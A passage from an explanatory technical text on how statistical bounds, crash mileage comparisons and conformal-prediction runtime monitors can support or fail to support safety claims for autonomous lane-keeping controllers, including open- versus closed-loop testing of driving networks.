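| Start | Share of drives | Violation rate | Expected violations in 1,000 drives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near the centre | 90% | 0.1% | 0.9 |
| Far out | 10% | 15% | 15 |
| All drives | 100% | 1.6% | 15.9 |

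The overall rate is $0.9\times0.001+0.1\times0.15=0.0159$, or 1.6%. This is 16 times the rate for a car that starts near the centre and about a ninth of the rate for one that starts far from it. A binomial bound on all the drives would be valid but would not show this difference. With 16 violations in 1,000 drives, the upper bound is 2.4% at 95% confidence, so a team with a limit of 3% would accept the controller, even though it would fail in about one of every seven drives for a driver who always switches it on far from the centre.

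The obvious remedy is a separate bound for each group. Suppose the campaign produced one violation in 900 near starts and 15 in 100 far starts. The bounds that hold jointly with 95% confidence are then 0.62% for near starts and 23.5% for far starts. These bounds are much more useful to a driver, but both are loose because each uses only part of the data.

Tightening the bounds to 0.5% at 99% confidence takes 919 clean drives in each group. If only one random start in ten falls into a group, the team needs about 9,190 drives to collect them. A simulator can avoid this waste by drawing starts directly from the group, but the number of groups grows quickly. Five ranges of cross-track error, five of heading, four speeds and three levels of light make 300 groups, which require 275,700 clean drives before any correction for making 300 statements. Spreading 1,000 drives over 100 groups leaves ten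 for each, and ten clean drives give a bound of only 26% at 95% confidence.

The team also has to define the groups before it looks at the violations. If it draws the boundaries around the places where violations happened to occur, the group outside them will look less prone to violations than it is.

Dividing drives into any finite number of groups does not give a guarantee for an individual drive, because starting states and noise vary within each group. Even a barrier certificate, which covers every starting state in a region, averages over the noise.

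Crash statistics for driverless taxis are averages, which can conceal a lot about a single drive. ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds* reports that the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) compared about 50 million driverless miles by the taxi company Waymo with human driving in the same areas. The IIHS counted crashes that a person would normally report to the police. Waymo's own published comparison covers 220.6 million miles up to March 2026 and includes a count of injury crashes.

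| City | Police-reportable crashes (IIHS) | Injury crashes (Waymo) |
|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 76% lower | 72% lower |
| Los Angeles | 71% lower | 62% lower |
| San Francisco | 35% lower | 90% lower |
| Austin | 4% higher | 79% lower |
| All cities in the comparison | 68% lower | 82% lower |

The IIHS cautioned that its sample for Austin was small. San Francisco is harder to explain because it has the best result of the four cities in one column and the second worst in the other. The two comparisons count different crashes over different periods, and Waymo also adjusts its human benchmark to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. The table doesn't indicate which of these differences matters. How much safer the cars are than human drivers, as measured in the table, depends on the city and the kind of crash.

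The safety specialist Phil Koopman argues that aggregate safety dashboards can work as public relations material that plays down edge cases, according to Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026).

### The next thousand turns

So far the question has been what a bound implies for one drive. A car in regular use makes many drives, and small probabilities add up. After 1,000 clean turns, the upper bound $\bar p$ at 95% confidence is 0.30%. At that rate, a run of 1,000 clean turns has a probability of 5%, so the next 1,000 turns have a 95% chance of including at least one violation. More generally, after $N$ clean turns with an error allowance of $\delta$, the chance of a violation in the next $M$ turns at this rate is

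$$1-(1-\bar p)^M = 1-\delta^{M/N}.$$

At 95% confidence, the upper bound on the probability of at least one failure reaches one half after 231 turns. A controller that completes a test without failing could therefore still be almost certain to fail in another test of the same length.

This is the highest rate that the test does not exclude, and the true rate may be far lower. Littlewood and Strigini calculated a forecast instead. They assumed a constant failure rate $\lambda$ and a prior belief that expresses ignorance about it. Their result matches a prior that treats all values of $\lambda$ as equally likely. After a clean period $t_0$, the updated belief about $\lambda$ has the density $t_0e^{-\lambda t_0}$, and the probability of surviving a further period $t$ is

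$$\int_0^\infty e^{-\lambda t}\,t_0e^{-\lambda t_0}\,d\lambda=\frac{t_0}{t_0+t}.$$

For $t=t_0$ this is one half, so a controller that has completed 1,000 turns without a failure has an even chance of completing another 1,000 without one. Someone with good reasons to expect a low failure rate can start from a more favourable prior and get better odds, but those odds then depend mostly on the reasons. In one of their examples, the goal is a median time to failure of a million hours and the test lasts only a thousand, so the observer essentially has to believe before the test that the goal is met.

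At a rate of 0.30%, a car that takes ten such turns a day has about one violation a month, and 10,000 such cars have about 300 a day. Aviation requirements are so strict because small failure rates add up across a fleet. Littlewood and Strigini mention a limit of one catastrophic failure per billion hours for critical aircraft systems. Even at this rate, they put the chance of at least one in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years at about 10%. Littlewood and Strigini (2014) quote a version of the requirement written for the whole fleet, which says that no catastrophic failure should be expected in the lifetime of all aircraft of one type.

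The expected number of violations depends only on the average rate, but their distribution across cars also depends on whether the same drivers always start far out. If every car makes 20 drives from the mixture above and each drive draws its starting position anew, 27% of cars have at least one violation. If instead one driver in ten always starts far out and the others never do, only 11% of cars have at least one, including 96% of the cars whose drivers start far out. The expected number of violations is about 0.32 per car in both cases.

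### How many miles would be enough

The best-known version of this argument is in *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND report that treats each mile driven on public roads as a trial and applies the same formula for zero failures. In 2013, crashes in the United States killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that the rate for driverless cars is no higher, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars running day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to do this. If one death occurred, the requirement would rise to about 435 million miles.

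Measuring the death rate takes far more driving than bounding it. Kalra and Paddock calculated that a fleet with the same death rate as human drivers would have to drive 8.8 billion miles, with about 96 deaths, to estimate that rate to within 20%. They concluded that test driving alone could not demonstrate safety with respect to deaths before the cars go on sale. Injuries and crashes are much more frequent, so a few million miles without any would be enough to demonstrate safety on those measures.

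In an exchange on a mailing list for safety engineers, a participant read from the RAND graph that about a million miles would be enough for crashes. Thomas (2016), in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take to Demonstrate Autonomous Vehicle*, replied that this holds only if the miles include the same range of conditions that human drivers face, at the same frequency, so a million miles on dry suburban roads would not count.

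*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) criticises RAND, MobilEye and Volvo for relying on the normal distribution, which is inaccurate when there are few crashes. This criticism does not apply to the two RAND figures above. The 275 million miles come from the exact binomial formula, and the 8.8 billion miles assume about 96 deaths, enough for the normal approximation to work well.

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, according to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*. This is close to RAND's figure of 275 million miles, but it does not settle the question about deaths, because RAND's figure requires that distance to be free of deaths. The benchmark of 1.09 also includes motorways and country roads, whereas Waymo's comparison covers city streets in five urban areas. Clubic reports that Waymo still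 has too few miles to analyse fatal crashes separately.

For less severe outcomes, the prediction from 2016 has held up well. In its June 2026 update, Waymo reported statistically significant results for Atlanta alone after 5.4 million miles. The published rates imply that its cars had about five injury crashes there, compared with about 36 at the human benchmark rate. A few million miles are enough to establish statistical significance when the difference is this large.

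Infobae objects that Waymo's total mileage is marginal compared with the three trillion miles Americans drive each year, which limits direct comparison. This hardly affects the statistics, because the uncertainty comes almost entirely from the smaller of the two samples. Waymo demonstrates this with an earlier count of 34 airbag crashes in 71.1 million miles, a rate 71% below the human benchmark. The confidence interval for this reduction barely changes once the human data exceed 100 million miles. Similarly, 1,000 turns without a violation give an upper bound of 0.30% on the violation rate per turn, whether the car will make a thousand more turns or a billion. The expected number of violations still grows with the number of turns.

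Most of the road evidence arrived after release, while the cars were carrying passengers, but Kalra and Paddock had asked what could be shown before release. Simulation helps to some extent. Bounding a lane keeper's violation rate at one in a million takes 3.0 million turns without a violation. Lindemann and colleagues note that CARLA runs in real time, so at 30 seconds a turn this would take one computer nearly three years, or a hundred computers ten days. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, observed that cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible. The main doubts are then about whether the test set-up and the rule for judging each run can be trusted, which for a lane keeper means the simulator and the specification.

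### Decisions about many drives

A bound on the average violation probability is the right kind of information for deciding whether to release a controller. Multiplying it by the number of drives bounds the expected number of violations, even if some drives are far riskier than others, so the decision doesn't require knowing which drives will fail. The bound is also available before any customer has driven, when there is no partial drive to observe.

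A team can also choose between controllers based on their violation rates, without predicting the outcome of any single drive, provided it expects drives similar to those tested. In the CARLA study by Lindemann and colleagues, the full-state imitation controller had 112 fewer violations per 1,000 drives over the whole turn than its barrier counterpart.

Choosing a controller by its average violation rate can still give a worse result than the data allow. Suppose controller A, the one in the mixture, violates the specification in 0.1% of drives from near starts and 15% from far ones, while controller B violates it in 1% of drives from either. B has the lower average, 1.0% against 1.6%, and a team that can install only one of them should probably choose it. But from near starts, which make up nine drives in ten, B's violation rate is ten times A's. If the car can measure its position when the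 driver switches the system on, it could use A for near starts and B for far ones, which would lower the overall rate to 0.19%. A team that had computed only the two averages would have no reason to try this.

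## Predicting a violation during the drive

When one of two controllers is selected at the start of a drive, the only information available is the car's starting position. A few seconds later, there is also a record of how the controller has driven from that position. A monitor, a program that runs alongside the controller, can use this record to predict the rest of the drive. Predictions are sometimes wrong, so the monitor has to allow for their likely error. Lindemann and colleagues did this with conformal prediction in their runtime study of the CARLA lane keepers.

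### An error bound from ranks

Suppose a team has measured the prediction error on 19 recorded drives and is about to record another. If all 20 drives are independent draws from the same distribution, the new error is equally likely to have any rank among the 20 errors. It has a one in 20 chance of being the largest, so with 95% probability it is no larger than the largest of the 19 recorded errors.

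For $k$ recorded errors, sorted as $R^{(1)}\le\dots\le R^{(k)}$, and an error allowance of $\delta$, the same argument gives the bound

$$C=R^{(p)},\qquad p=\lceil (k+1)(1-\delta)\rceil .$$

The new error is at most $C$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. If $p$ exceeds $k$, no finite bound exists. For $\delta=0.05$, this happens with fewer than 19 recorded drives.

The argument works for any distribution of errors and any predictor, although a poor predictor produces a large $C$. It requires the $k+1$ drives to be exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely. Drives sampled independently from one distribution are exchangeable. As *Efficient Quantification of Time-Series Prediction Error* (2025) points out, only whole trajectories have to be exchangeable, so successive states within a drive may be strongly correlated. The recorded errors must also come from a calibration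 set of drives that the predictor did not train on, because its errors on training drives tend to be smaller than its errors on new drives.

### The direct method

Lindemann and colleagues apply the ranking argument to robustness. A predictor uses the states up to time $t$ to predict the states that follow. The CARLA experiment used an LSTM, a neural network for sequences that carries a memory from one step to the next.

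To calibrate the monitor, the team cuts each calibration drive at time $t$ and lets the predictor fill in the rest. The recorded beginning and the predicted remainder together have a robustness $\hat\rho$. The full recording gives the true robustness $\rho$, and the error is

$$R=\hat\rho-\rho ,$$

which is positive when the prediction was too optimistic. The 95% bound on these errors is $C$.

During a new drive, the monitor computes $\hat\rho$ at time $t$ and subtracts $C$. If the result is positive, the drive passes. Otherwise the monitor raises an alarm.

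In the invented drive from the worked example, the monitor could check $\phi_{\text{late}}$ (within 2.25 m after ten seconds) at the twelfth second. The car is 0.4 m off the path at that point, and its predicted later peak is 0.9 m, so the predicted robustness is 1.35 m. With a $C$ of 0.5 m, the drive passes with 0.85 m to spare. The car's deviation later peaks at 1.1 m, which makes the true robustness 1.15 m. The prediction was 0.2 m too high, within the 0.5 m bound.

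An alarm means only that the monitor can't rule out a violation. If $\hat\rho$ is 0.3 m and $C$ is 0.5 m, the monitor raises an alarm even though it predicts no violation.

Because the predictor outputs states rather than verdicts, the same predictor works for any specification on those states. A team that changes the specification only has to recompute $C$ from the calibration drives. *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to drives whose distribution differs from that of the calibration data by a limited amount.

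### The indirect method

The direct method gives one number for the whole drive, which does not show where the trouble is likely to occur. The indirect method bounds the prediction error at each future step $\tau$ separately. If the predicted cross-track error is $\hat c_\tau$ and its error bound is $C_\tau$, the worst-case margin at that step is

$$2.25-|\hat c_\tau|-C_\tau .$$

The monitor then combines these margins using the usual min and max rules, and the drive passes if the result is positive. An engineer can see which step and which part of the specification caused an alarm, and the car could use this to change its plan.

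All the bounds must hold together. For $H$ future steps, Lindemann and colleagues give each step an error allowance of $\delta/H$, so that the chance of at least one failure is no more than $\delta$. A finite bound at each step then requires

$$(k+1)\left(1-\frac{\delta}{H}\right)\le k,\qquad\text{which means}\qquad k\ \ge\ \frac{H}{\delta}-1 .$$

For 200 steps and $\delta=0.05$, this is $200/0.05-1=3{,}999$ calibration drives, compared with 19 for the direct method. At 30 seconds a drive, one computer running CARLA in real time would need about 33 hours to record them. Lindemann and colleagues tested only the direct method in their CARLA experiment, where the 200 calibration drives would have been enough for only ten steps.

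They tested both methods on a simulated F-16 fighter that must stay above 750 m for the next 200 steps, or two seconds. They had 5,680 calibration flights, just enough for $C_\tau$ to be the largest error recorded at each step. Of 100 test flights, none that passed under either method went on to violate the condition. The indirect method gave lower robustness estimates, as expected with such cautious margins.

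### One check on a left turn

In CARLA, Lindemann and colleagues recorded 1,000 drives for each of two controllers, one trained by imitation and one with a barrier function. They used 700 of each controller's drives to train the predictors, 200 for calibration and 100 for testing. The specifications were $\phi_{\text{late}}$ and $\phi_{\text{rec}}$, which requires recovery from errors above 1.25 m. The monitor checked each drive once, at step 273 for the imitation controller and step 190 for the barrier controller. The two controllers' recordings had different sampling rates, and at these steps the cars were at about the same place in the turn.

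The table gives the results for the 100 test drives of each controller, with $\delta=0.05$. The last column shows how many violations to expect in 100 drives at the rates that Lindemann and colleagues found offline for the full-state controllers.

| Controller and condition | Prediction error within $C$ | Passed, then violated | Violations expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation, within 2.25 m after 10 s | 95 | 1 | 2.5 |
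| Barrier, within 2.25 m after 10 s | 95 | 0 | 0 |
| Imitation, recovery after 10 s | 98 | 1 | 29.7 |
| Barrier, recovery after 10 s | 92 | 2 | 2.6 |

The offline rates may not apply exactly to the runtime study. That study describes the road as a long 180-degree left turn, while the offline study calls it a double left turn. The road is probably the same, since two 90-degree turns would fit both descriptions and the runtime study says it reuses the earlier case study. The runtime study doesn't specify which of the four controllers it used, but it probably used the full-state pair.

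The lowest figure in the table, 92, is below the promised 95. This could be a sign of a mistake, but the promise is an average over all the calibration sets that the team might have drawn. Lindemann and colleagues drew one set and kept it for all the test drives. For a fixed calibration set, the true coverage (the share of all future drives whose error stays within $C$) is a bit above or below 95%. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, give its distribution, which goes back to Vladimir Vovk:

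$$\text{coverage}\sim\mathrm{Beta}(k+1-l,\ l),\qquad l=\lfloor (k+1)\delta\rfloor .$$

With 200 calibration drives, $l$ is 10 and the distribution is Beta(191, 10). Its mean is 95.0% and its standard deviation 1.5 percentage points.

Counting only 100 test drives adds more variation. The count follows a Beta-binomial distribution, which *Conformal Prediction for Distribution-to-Distribution Regression* (2026) derives by averaging the binomial distribution over the Beta distribution. Its standard deviation here is 2.7. The probability is 16.5% for a count of 92 or lower and 17.6% for a count of 98 or higher. If the four results were independent, there would be about an even chance that at least one would be 92 or lower. A count of 92 is therefore within ordinary sampling error.

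More calibration drives would reduce the variation in coverage. The variance formula in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) gives a standard deviation of about 0.7 points for 1,000 drives, the number that Angelopoulos and Bates recommend for most purposes. A team with only 200 drives can set $C$ to the 196th smallest error instead of the 191st, which gives at least 95% coverage with 97% confidence over the draw of the calibration set.

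### What a pass guarantees

Suppose a drive passes and then violates its specification. Its predicted robustness was above $C$ and its true robustness was zero or less, so the error $\hat\rho-\rho$ was larger than $C$. Such an error has a probability of at most $\delta$, and therefore

$$P(\text{pass and violation})\le\delta .$$

This bounds how often the two events happen together, as a share of all drives. A driver whose car has just passed would rather know the chance of a violation given the pass, which is

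$$P(\text{violation}\mid\text{pass})=\frac{P(\text{pass and violation})}{P(\text{pass})}\le\frac{\delta}{P(\text{pass})}.$$

Lindemann and colleagues prove that the specification holds with a probability of at least $1-\delta$ if $\hat\rho>C$. They note in a footnote that all probabilities in the paper are unconditional, so $\delta$ bounds the fraction of all drives that pass this test and still violate the specification, not the violation rate among drives that pass. If only 40% of drives pass, up to 12.5% of those ($0.05/0.4$) may be violations at $\delta=0.05$.

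The guarantee is also weak when violations are rare. If fewer than 5% of drives violate the specification, a monitor that passes every drive meets the 5% bound. At the offline violation rates, this applies to three of the four rows in the table. The most worrying is the barrier controller's recovery row, where about 2.6 violations were expected in 100 test drives and the monitor passed two drives that then violated the specification. This result agrees with the theorem, but the monitor may have missed nearly every violation.

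The imitation controller's recovery row is much better evidence. At a violation rate of 29.7%, about 30 of the 100 test drives should have failed, and only one failing drive passed the check. The guarantee is also somewhat informative here, because if at most 5% of all drives pass the check and then fail, at most 5/29.7, or 17%, of the failing drives can pass it.

Lindemann and colleagues don't report how many good drives raised an alarm. That number matters because a monitor that never passed a drive would score zero in the "passed, then violated" column. False alarms are a concern for the barrier controller on the recovery condition, because 7% of its successful offline drives met the condition by 1.5 cm or less. A $C$ of only 1.5 cm would flag all of those drives, even if every prediction were exact.

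The guarantee is more useful when $\delta$ is well below the violation rate. If 2.5% of drives contain a violation, $\delta$ must be at most 0.25% to ensure that at least 90% of violations raise an alarm. This requires at least 399 calibration drives instead of 19. With 399, $C$ is the largest error among them, which produces more false alarms.

### Bounding missed alarms and false alarms

A more direct approach is to calibrate on the failing drives alone. Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*, require a warning system to satisfy

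$$P(\text{alarm}\mid\text{unsafe})\ge 1-\varepsilon .$$

For a lane keeper, the team would compute the predicted robustness of each recorded drive that later failed, and sort these values. The value for a new failing drive is equally likely to fall at any rank among them. If there are 19 failing drives and the monitor raises an alarm whenever the predicted robustness is no higher than the highest of their values, it misses at most 5% of failing drives on average.

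Passing every drive no longer meets the bound, but failing drives are hard to collect from a good controller. At a violation rate of 2.5%, collecting 19 failing drives takes about 760 drives, and the 200 calibration drives in the CARLA experiment would contain about five. Luo and colleagues prove a limit that applies to this rule and any other that uses only the order of the predicted scores. With $M$ unsafe examples, the share of safe cases that raise an alarm is at least $1-(1+M)\varepsilon$, which is 70% for five failing drives and $\varepsilon=0.05$. The method could not be used for the barrier controller on $\phi_{\text{late}}$, which had no offline violations. Using failures from a targeted search would not solve the problem, because they may look quite different from failures in normal use.

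Luo and colleagues stress how few examples their method needs. They compare it with Hoeffding's inequality, which requires about 600 unsafe examples to show a miss rate below 5% with 95% confidence, even for a threshold fixed in advance. The difference is much smaller with an exact calculation. If the threshold is the highest value among 59 failing drives, that particular monitor's miss rate is at most 5% with 95% confidence. With 19 failing drives, the miss rate is at most 5% only on average over calibration sets.

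That average may be good enough for one driver, who will rarely experience more than one dangerous situation. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that it may reassure a fleet operator less, because the warning system could fail in many cars at once. They tested the method on real driving data, using it to warn about other vehicles coming too close. Most of their experiments used only about 50 unsafe examples. The miss rates stayed within the bound, and in many set-ups fewer than 1% of safe situations raised an alarm.

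When violations are rare, most alarms can be false even if the monitor has a low false-alarm rate. Suppose 25 of 1,000 drives fail, and a monitor catches 95% of these and raises a false alarm on 5% of the rest. It raises about 24 correct alarms and 49 false ones, so about two in three are false. A driver may soon start to ignore the alarms.

A team with too few failing drives can limit false alarms instead, since this requires only good drives. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) does this for robots that learned to follow instructions. It sets an alarm threshold for each moment of a run so that at most a chosen share of successful runs ever cross it. The threshold does not limit missed alarms. With a 10% limit on false alarms, *CURA* (2026), a monitor for software agents that operate a computer, flagged 5.6% of successful test runs on average but caught only 41% of the failures.

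### Checks repeated during the drive

The CARLA monitor made one check per drive, at a step chosen in advance. A monitor in a car would check many times a second, but the 5% applies to each check separately. If a drive has 20 checks, the chance that at least one wrongly passes it could be much higher than 5%. Adding the 20 allowances gives an upper bound of 100%, which guarantees nothing. This is serious if a pass allows the driver to look away from the road.

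Dividing $\delta$ by the number of checks restores the guarantee, but 20 checks then take at least 399 calibration drives, by the same formula as for the indirect method. Another solution needs fewer drives: record only the most optimistic error from all the checks in each calibration drive, and compute one $C$ from these values. This again works with 19 drives, but the hardest check, often the earliest, determines the margin for the whole drive. *Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations* (2026) compares the two kinds of guarantee and finds that the stronger one, which covers a whole episode, has larger error margins.

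Each added check gives the monitor another chance to flag a drive, which can reduce missed alarms but increase false ones. A bound on missed alarms that holds for one check therefore still holds when the monitor adds others, but a bound on false alarms may not. If each of 200 checks flags 1% of good drives, the share of good drives flagged at least once is 1% when every check flags the same drives and 87% when the checks are independent.

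*CURA* includes a version designed for checks at every step. The monitor starts with one unit of imaginary money and bets at each step that the run is not behaving like a successful one. The odds are set so that its money does not grow on average during a successful run. By Ville's inequality, the chance that its money ever reaches 10 units in such a run is at most 10%, however often it checks, so raising an alarm at 10 units keeps the false alarm rate over the entire run to at most 10%. In tests, the monitor raised an alarm in 9.7% of successful runs. This version reacted earlier than the one with a fixed threshold but detected fewer failures.

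Calibrating on errors from the current drive requires no earlier recordings, but the ranking argument no longer applies because successive errors resemble each other. *Predictive Conformal Slip Monitoring* (2026) tried this on race cars to predict loss of grip. The errors were strongly related over time for every driver, and the monitor raised too many false alarms to be usable. The test was also poor, because its 14 incidents were penalties for leaving the track, which a driver can incur without losing grip.

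### Monitors for lane keeping on the road

Recent work has moved from simulated controllers towards production lane-keeping systems, whose software outsiders can't inspect. *Bridging Human Oversight and Black-box Driver Assistance* (2025) uses a model that processes images and text to predict these systems' failures one to three seconds ahead and explain them to the driver. Its training strategies improved the F1 score, which combines missed and false alarms, by 12.4%. This score measures average performance on a test set and doesn't guarantee a limit on the share of failures the monitor will miss.

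*Silence Is Not Assurance* (2026) examines the indicator that shows drivers whether the system has detected the lane. The indicator can keep showing normal operation while a lane departure develops, so the driver may keep relying on the system and respond too late. It displays the system's own assessment of its perception, which the driver cannot check. A runtime monitor that wrongly passes a drive could mislead a driver in the same way.

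A car can also check a manoeuvre before starting it. *Equalized Coverage in Motion Control Performance Prediction for Self-Adaptive Road Vehicles* (2026) uses conformal prediction to bound how far a car will deviate sideways from its planned path. In its example, a car 1.96 m wide approaches an obstacle in a lane 3.47 m wide, and can either change lanes or stop. The car has about 0.75 m of space on each side, which is a third of the limit in the CARLA study. It rejects any manoeuvre whose bound exceeds this space. If it rejects every option, it slows to a controlled stop in its lane.

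### Whether the car can still recover

An alarm is useful only if it leaves a driver or backup controller time to prevent the violation. The car from the bicycle model points 0.1 radians away from the path and drifts outwards at 0.55 m per second. On a straight road, turning the front wheels by about 11 degrees brings its heading back in line with the path in 0.23 seconds, during which it drifts another 6 cm. A backup controller that reacts at once can keep the car within 2.25 m of the path if the alarm comes when the car is 2.15 m away. A driver who takes a second to react needs the alarm before the car is 1.63 m away.

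The CARLA results show whether each prediction was right but not how early it came, because they give the time of the check as a step number and don't report when the violations happened.

Feldman, Harp and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing*, count a late alarm as a missed one. Their monitor must warn a test pilot at least 0.25 seconds before the aircraft's sideways acceleration exceeds a limit. They calibrated it on data from 50 simulated flights that broke the limit, taken 0.25 seconds before each failure. Over 10 such datasets, each tested on 500 flights, the average share of missed or late alarms stayed within the chosen bound.

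They also tried simpler versions of their full method, which compares the predicted acceleration with past safe and unsafe flights. The full method beat all of them except one, which compared the predicted acceleration with the limit. Using the current acceleration instead of the predicted one worked less well. A lane keeper also has an explicit limit, so its monitor may only need to compare the predicted cross-track error with that limit.

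A quarter of a second's warning is enough for a backup controller but too short for most drivers. The same calibration works for longer warning times, but predictions further ahead are less accurate, so keeping the same miss rate usually means more false alarms. The warning time also can't exceed the prediction horizon, which was five steps for the collision monitor in *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios* (2025).

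If a share $p$ of drives would fail, the monitor misses a share $\varepsilon$ of these, and the driver or backup saves a share $r$ of the drives with a timely alarm, the remaining violation rate is

$$p\,\bigl(1-(1-\varepsilon)\,r\bigr),$$

provided that no intervention causes a violation in a drive that would have been fine. For a controller that fails in 2.5% of drives, a monitor with 5% missed alarms and a backup that saves half of the rest reduce the rate to 1.31%. Eliminating the missed alarms would lower it only to 1.25%, whereas a backup that saves 90% would lower it to 0.36%.

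## Data recorded under a different controller

In the offline verification described so far, the controller under test steered every drive. In research on driving networks, "offline" often refers instead to a test on data recorded while a person or another program was driving. Researchers feed the recorded images or states to the network and compare its steering output, which never controls the car, with what the driver did at each moment. This is also called an open-loop test, as opposed to a closed-loop test, in which the network steers.

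An open-loop test is cheap and repeatable, and it can use video from real roads without putting anyone at risk. But it produces an average steering error, and a violation has to be judged over a whole drive.

### Same steering error, different drive

In the earlier bicycle-model example, a constant steering error of one degree to one side took the car nearly two metres off the path in four seconds. If the error switches sides every frame, at ten frames a second, the car is only about 4 cm off after the same time. An open-loop test gives both faults the same average absolute error of one degree.

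The score also doesn't measure whether a network would correct its drift, because the recorded driver may never have left the centre of the lane. Two networks can output the same steering on every recorded frame but steer in opposite directions once the car is half a metre off centre.

### How mistakes compound

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the loss from such mistakes can grow with the square of the drive's length. The loss at each step is between 0 and 1, for example 1 if the car is off the path and 0 otherwise. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) states their result for an expert that always takes the same action in the same state. If the imitator picks a different action with probability $\varepsilon$ per step in the states that the expert visits, its total loss over $H$ steps exceeds the expert's by at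 most on the order of $\min\{H,\varepsilon H^2\}$.

The square comes from a short argument. Until its first mistake, the imitator has done exactly what the expert would have done, so the car is still in a state that the expert visits. The chance that the first mistake falls on step $t$ is therefore at most $\varepsilon$. In the worst case the car never recovers, and that step and all later ones cost 1 each. Adding up the possibilities gives

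$$\sum_{t=1}^{H}\varepsilon\,(H-t+1)=\varepsilon\,\frac{H(H+1)}{2}.$$

The growth is linear only if the imitator always returns to the path within a fixed number of steps $k$ and then errs no more often than before. It then makes about $\varepsilon H$ mistakes, each of which keeps it off the path for at most $k$ steps, so the total is at most about $\varepsilon Hk$ steps. The table compares the two cases for a network that makes 20 decisions a second and gets 99.99% of them right on the expert's states.

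| Drive | Steps | Steps off the path, no recovery | Steps off the path, recovery within 1 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 600 | up to 18 (3%) | up to 1.2 (0.2%) |
| 5 minutes | 6,000 | up to 1,800 (30%) | up to 12 (0.2%) |

The open-loop score is 99.99% in all four cases. A team can't use it to determine which column applies, because recovery happens in states that the expert's recordings may not contain.

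Once off the expert's path, the imitator may keep making mistakes, even if the expert could recover from them. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, addressed this by training the learner to perform well on the observations its own actions produce. If the imitator rarely errs in those states and the expert could undo any single mistake within $k$ steps, the growth in error is linear again. Some tasks don't allow recovery, and *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* proves that in the worst case an imitator that can consult the expert during training does no better than one that can't.

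The argument treats each action as right or wrong, which suits a choice between a few buttons better than a steering angle. A network almost never outputs exactly the expert's angle, so without a tolerance it errs at almost every step. With a tolerance of, for example, half a degree, the car still deviates slightly from the expert's states even when every output counts as right. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that the error can then grow exponentially with the length of the task, and that longer demonstrations don't prevent this. A lane keeper's error would grow this way if its network steered further outwards the further the car was from the path.

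### Driving networks in both kinds of test

These are worst cases, so researchers have also measured how well open-loop scores predict how actual networks drive. In *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018) trained 45 networks to steer from camera images in CARLA. Each evaluation consisted of 25 trips through a town with other traffic. For the better half of the networks, in a town where none had trained, they compared the share of completed trips with the mean squared steering error on recorded drives.

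The magnitude of the correlation was only 0.39 when the recordings came from a forward-facing camera and an undisturbed expert. It rose to 0.54 when the recordings included steering disturbances, and to 0.77 when cameras pointing 30 degrees left and right were added. The side cameras show roughly what a car heading the wrong way would see, so they test the network on views outside the expert's usual ones.

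Two of the networks had the same mean squared error in the new town, 0.0066, but one completed 1 trip out of 25 and the other completed 14. Codevilla and colleagues also checked whether a developer varying one training choice at a time could use an error score to pick the best driver. Mean squared error gave the right choice in 6 of 12 comparisons, and counting the frames in which the error exceeded 10% of the expert's steering angle gave it in 10. Adding up errors over successive frames, which should expose a constant bias, didn't improve the correlation.

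Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues (2019), in *Comparing Offline and Online Testing of Deep Neural Networks*, ran open-loop and closed-loop tests on the same simulated scenarios. They used two public networks that had learned to steer from videos of human driving. A network passed the open-loop test if its average steering error was below 2.5 degrees, and the closed-loop test if the car stayed within about a metre of the lane centre. The results differed in 44% of 50 scenarios for one network and 34% for the other, and in every such case the network passed the open-loop test but failed the closed-loop test. In one scenario, the steering error was below one degree in every frame, but the car still ended up more than 1.5 m from the lane centre.

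A larger study by the same group, *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?* (2021), tested three networks in 90 scenarios, some with rain, snow or fog. Offline and online tests disagreed in 46%, 63% or 60% of scenarios, depending on the network. This table adds up the results for the three networks.

| Open-loop result | Car stayed within about 1 m | Car strayed further |
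|---|---|---|
| Pass | 44 | 150 |
| Fail | 2 | 74 |

The car strayed in 83% of all runs and in 77% of the runs with an open-loop pass, so a pass was little help in predicting whether the car would stray. A fail was more informative, since the car strayed in 74 of the 76 runs with one. The researchers also looked for conditions, such as road shape or weather, in which the two tests would reliably agree, so that a team could skip the closed-loop test in those conditions. The best rule they found was right about 71% of the time.

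Part of the leniency probably comes from the 2.5-degree threshold. The 2021 study derived it as the steering error that moves a car one metre off centre in 2.7 seconds at 30 km/h. That is correct if the car's heading is 2.5 degrees off. If the front wheels are 2.5 degrees off, the car keeps turning, and the bicycle model puts it more than 4 m off centre after the same time. In that model, an error of about 0.6 degrees is enough to move the car one metre. The study reports that halving the threshold doesn't change its conclusion, but 1.25 degrees is still about twice that error. The weak correlation between the two measures, below 0.5 for each network, doesn't depend on any threshold.

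### A replication with the opposite result

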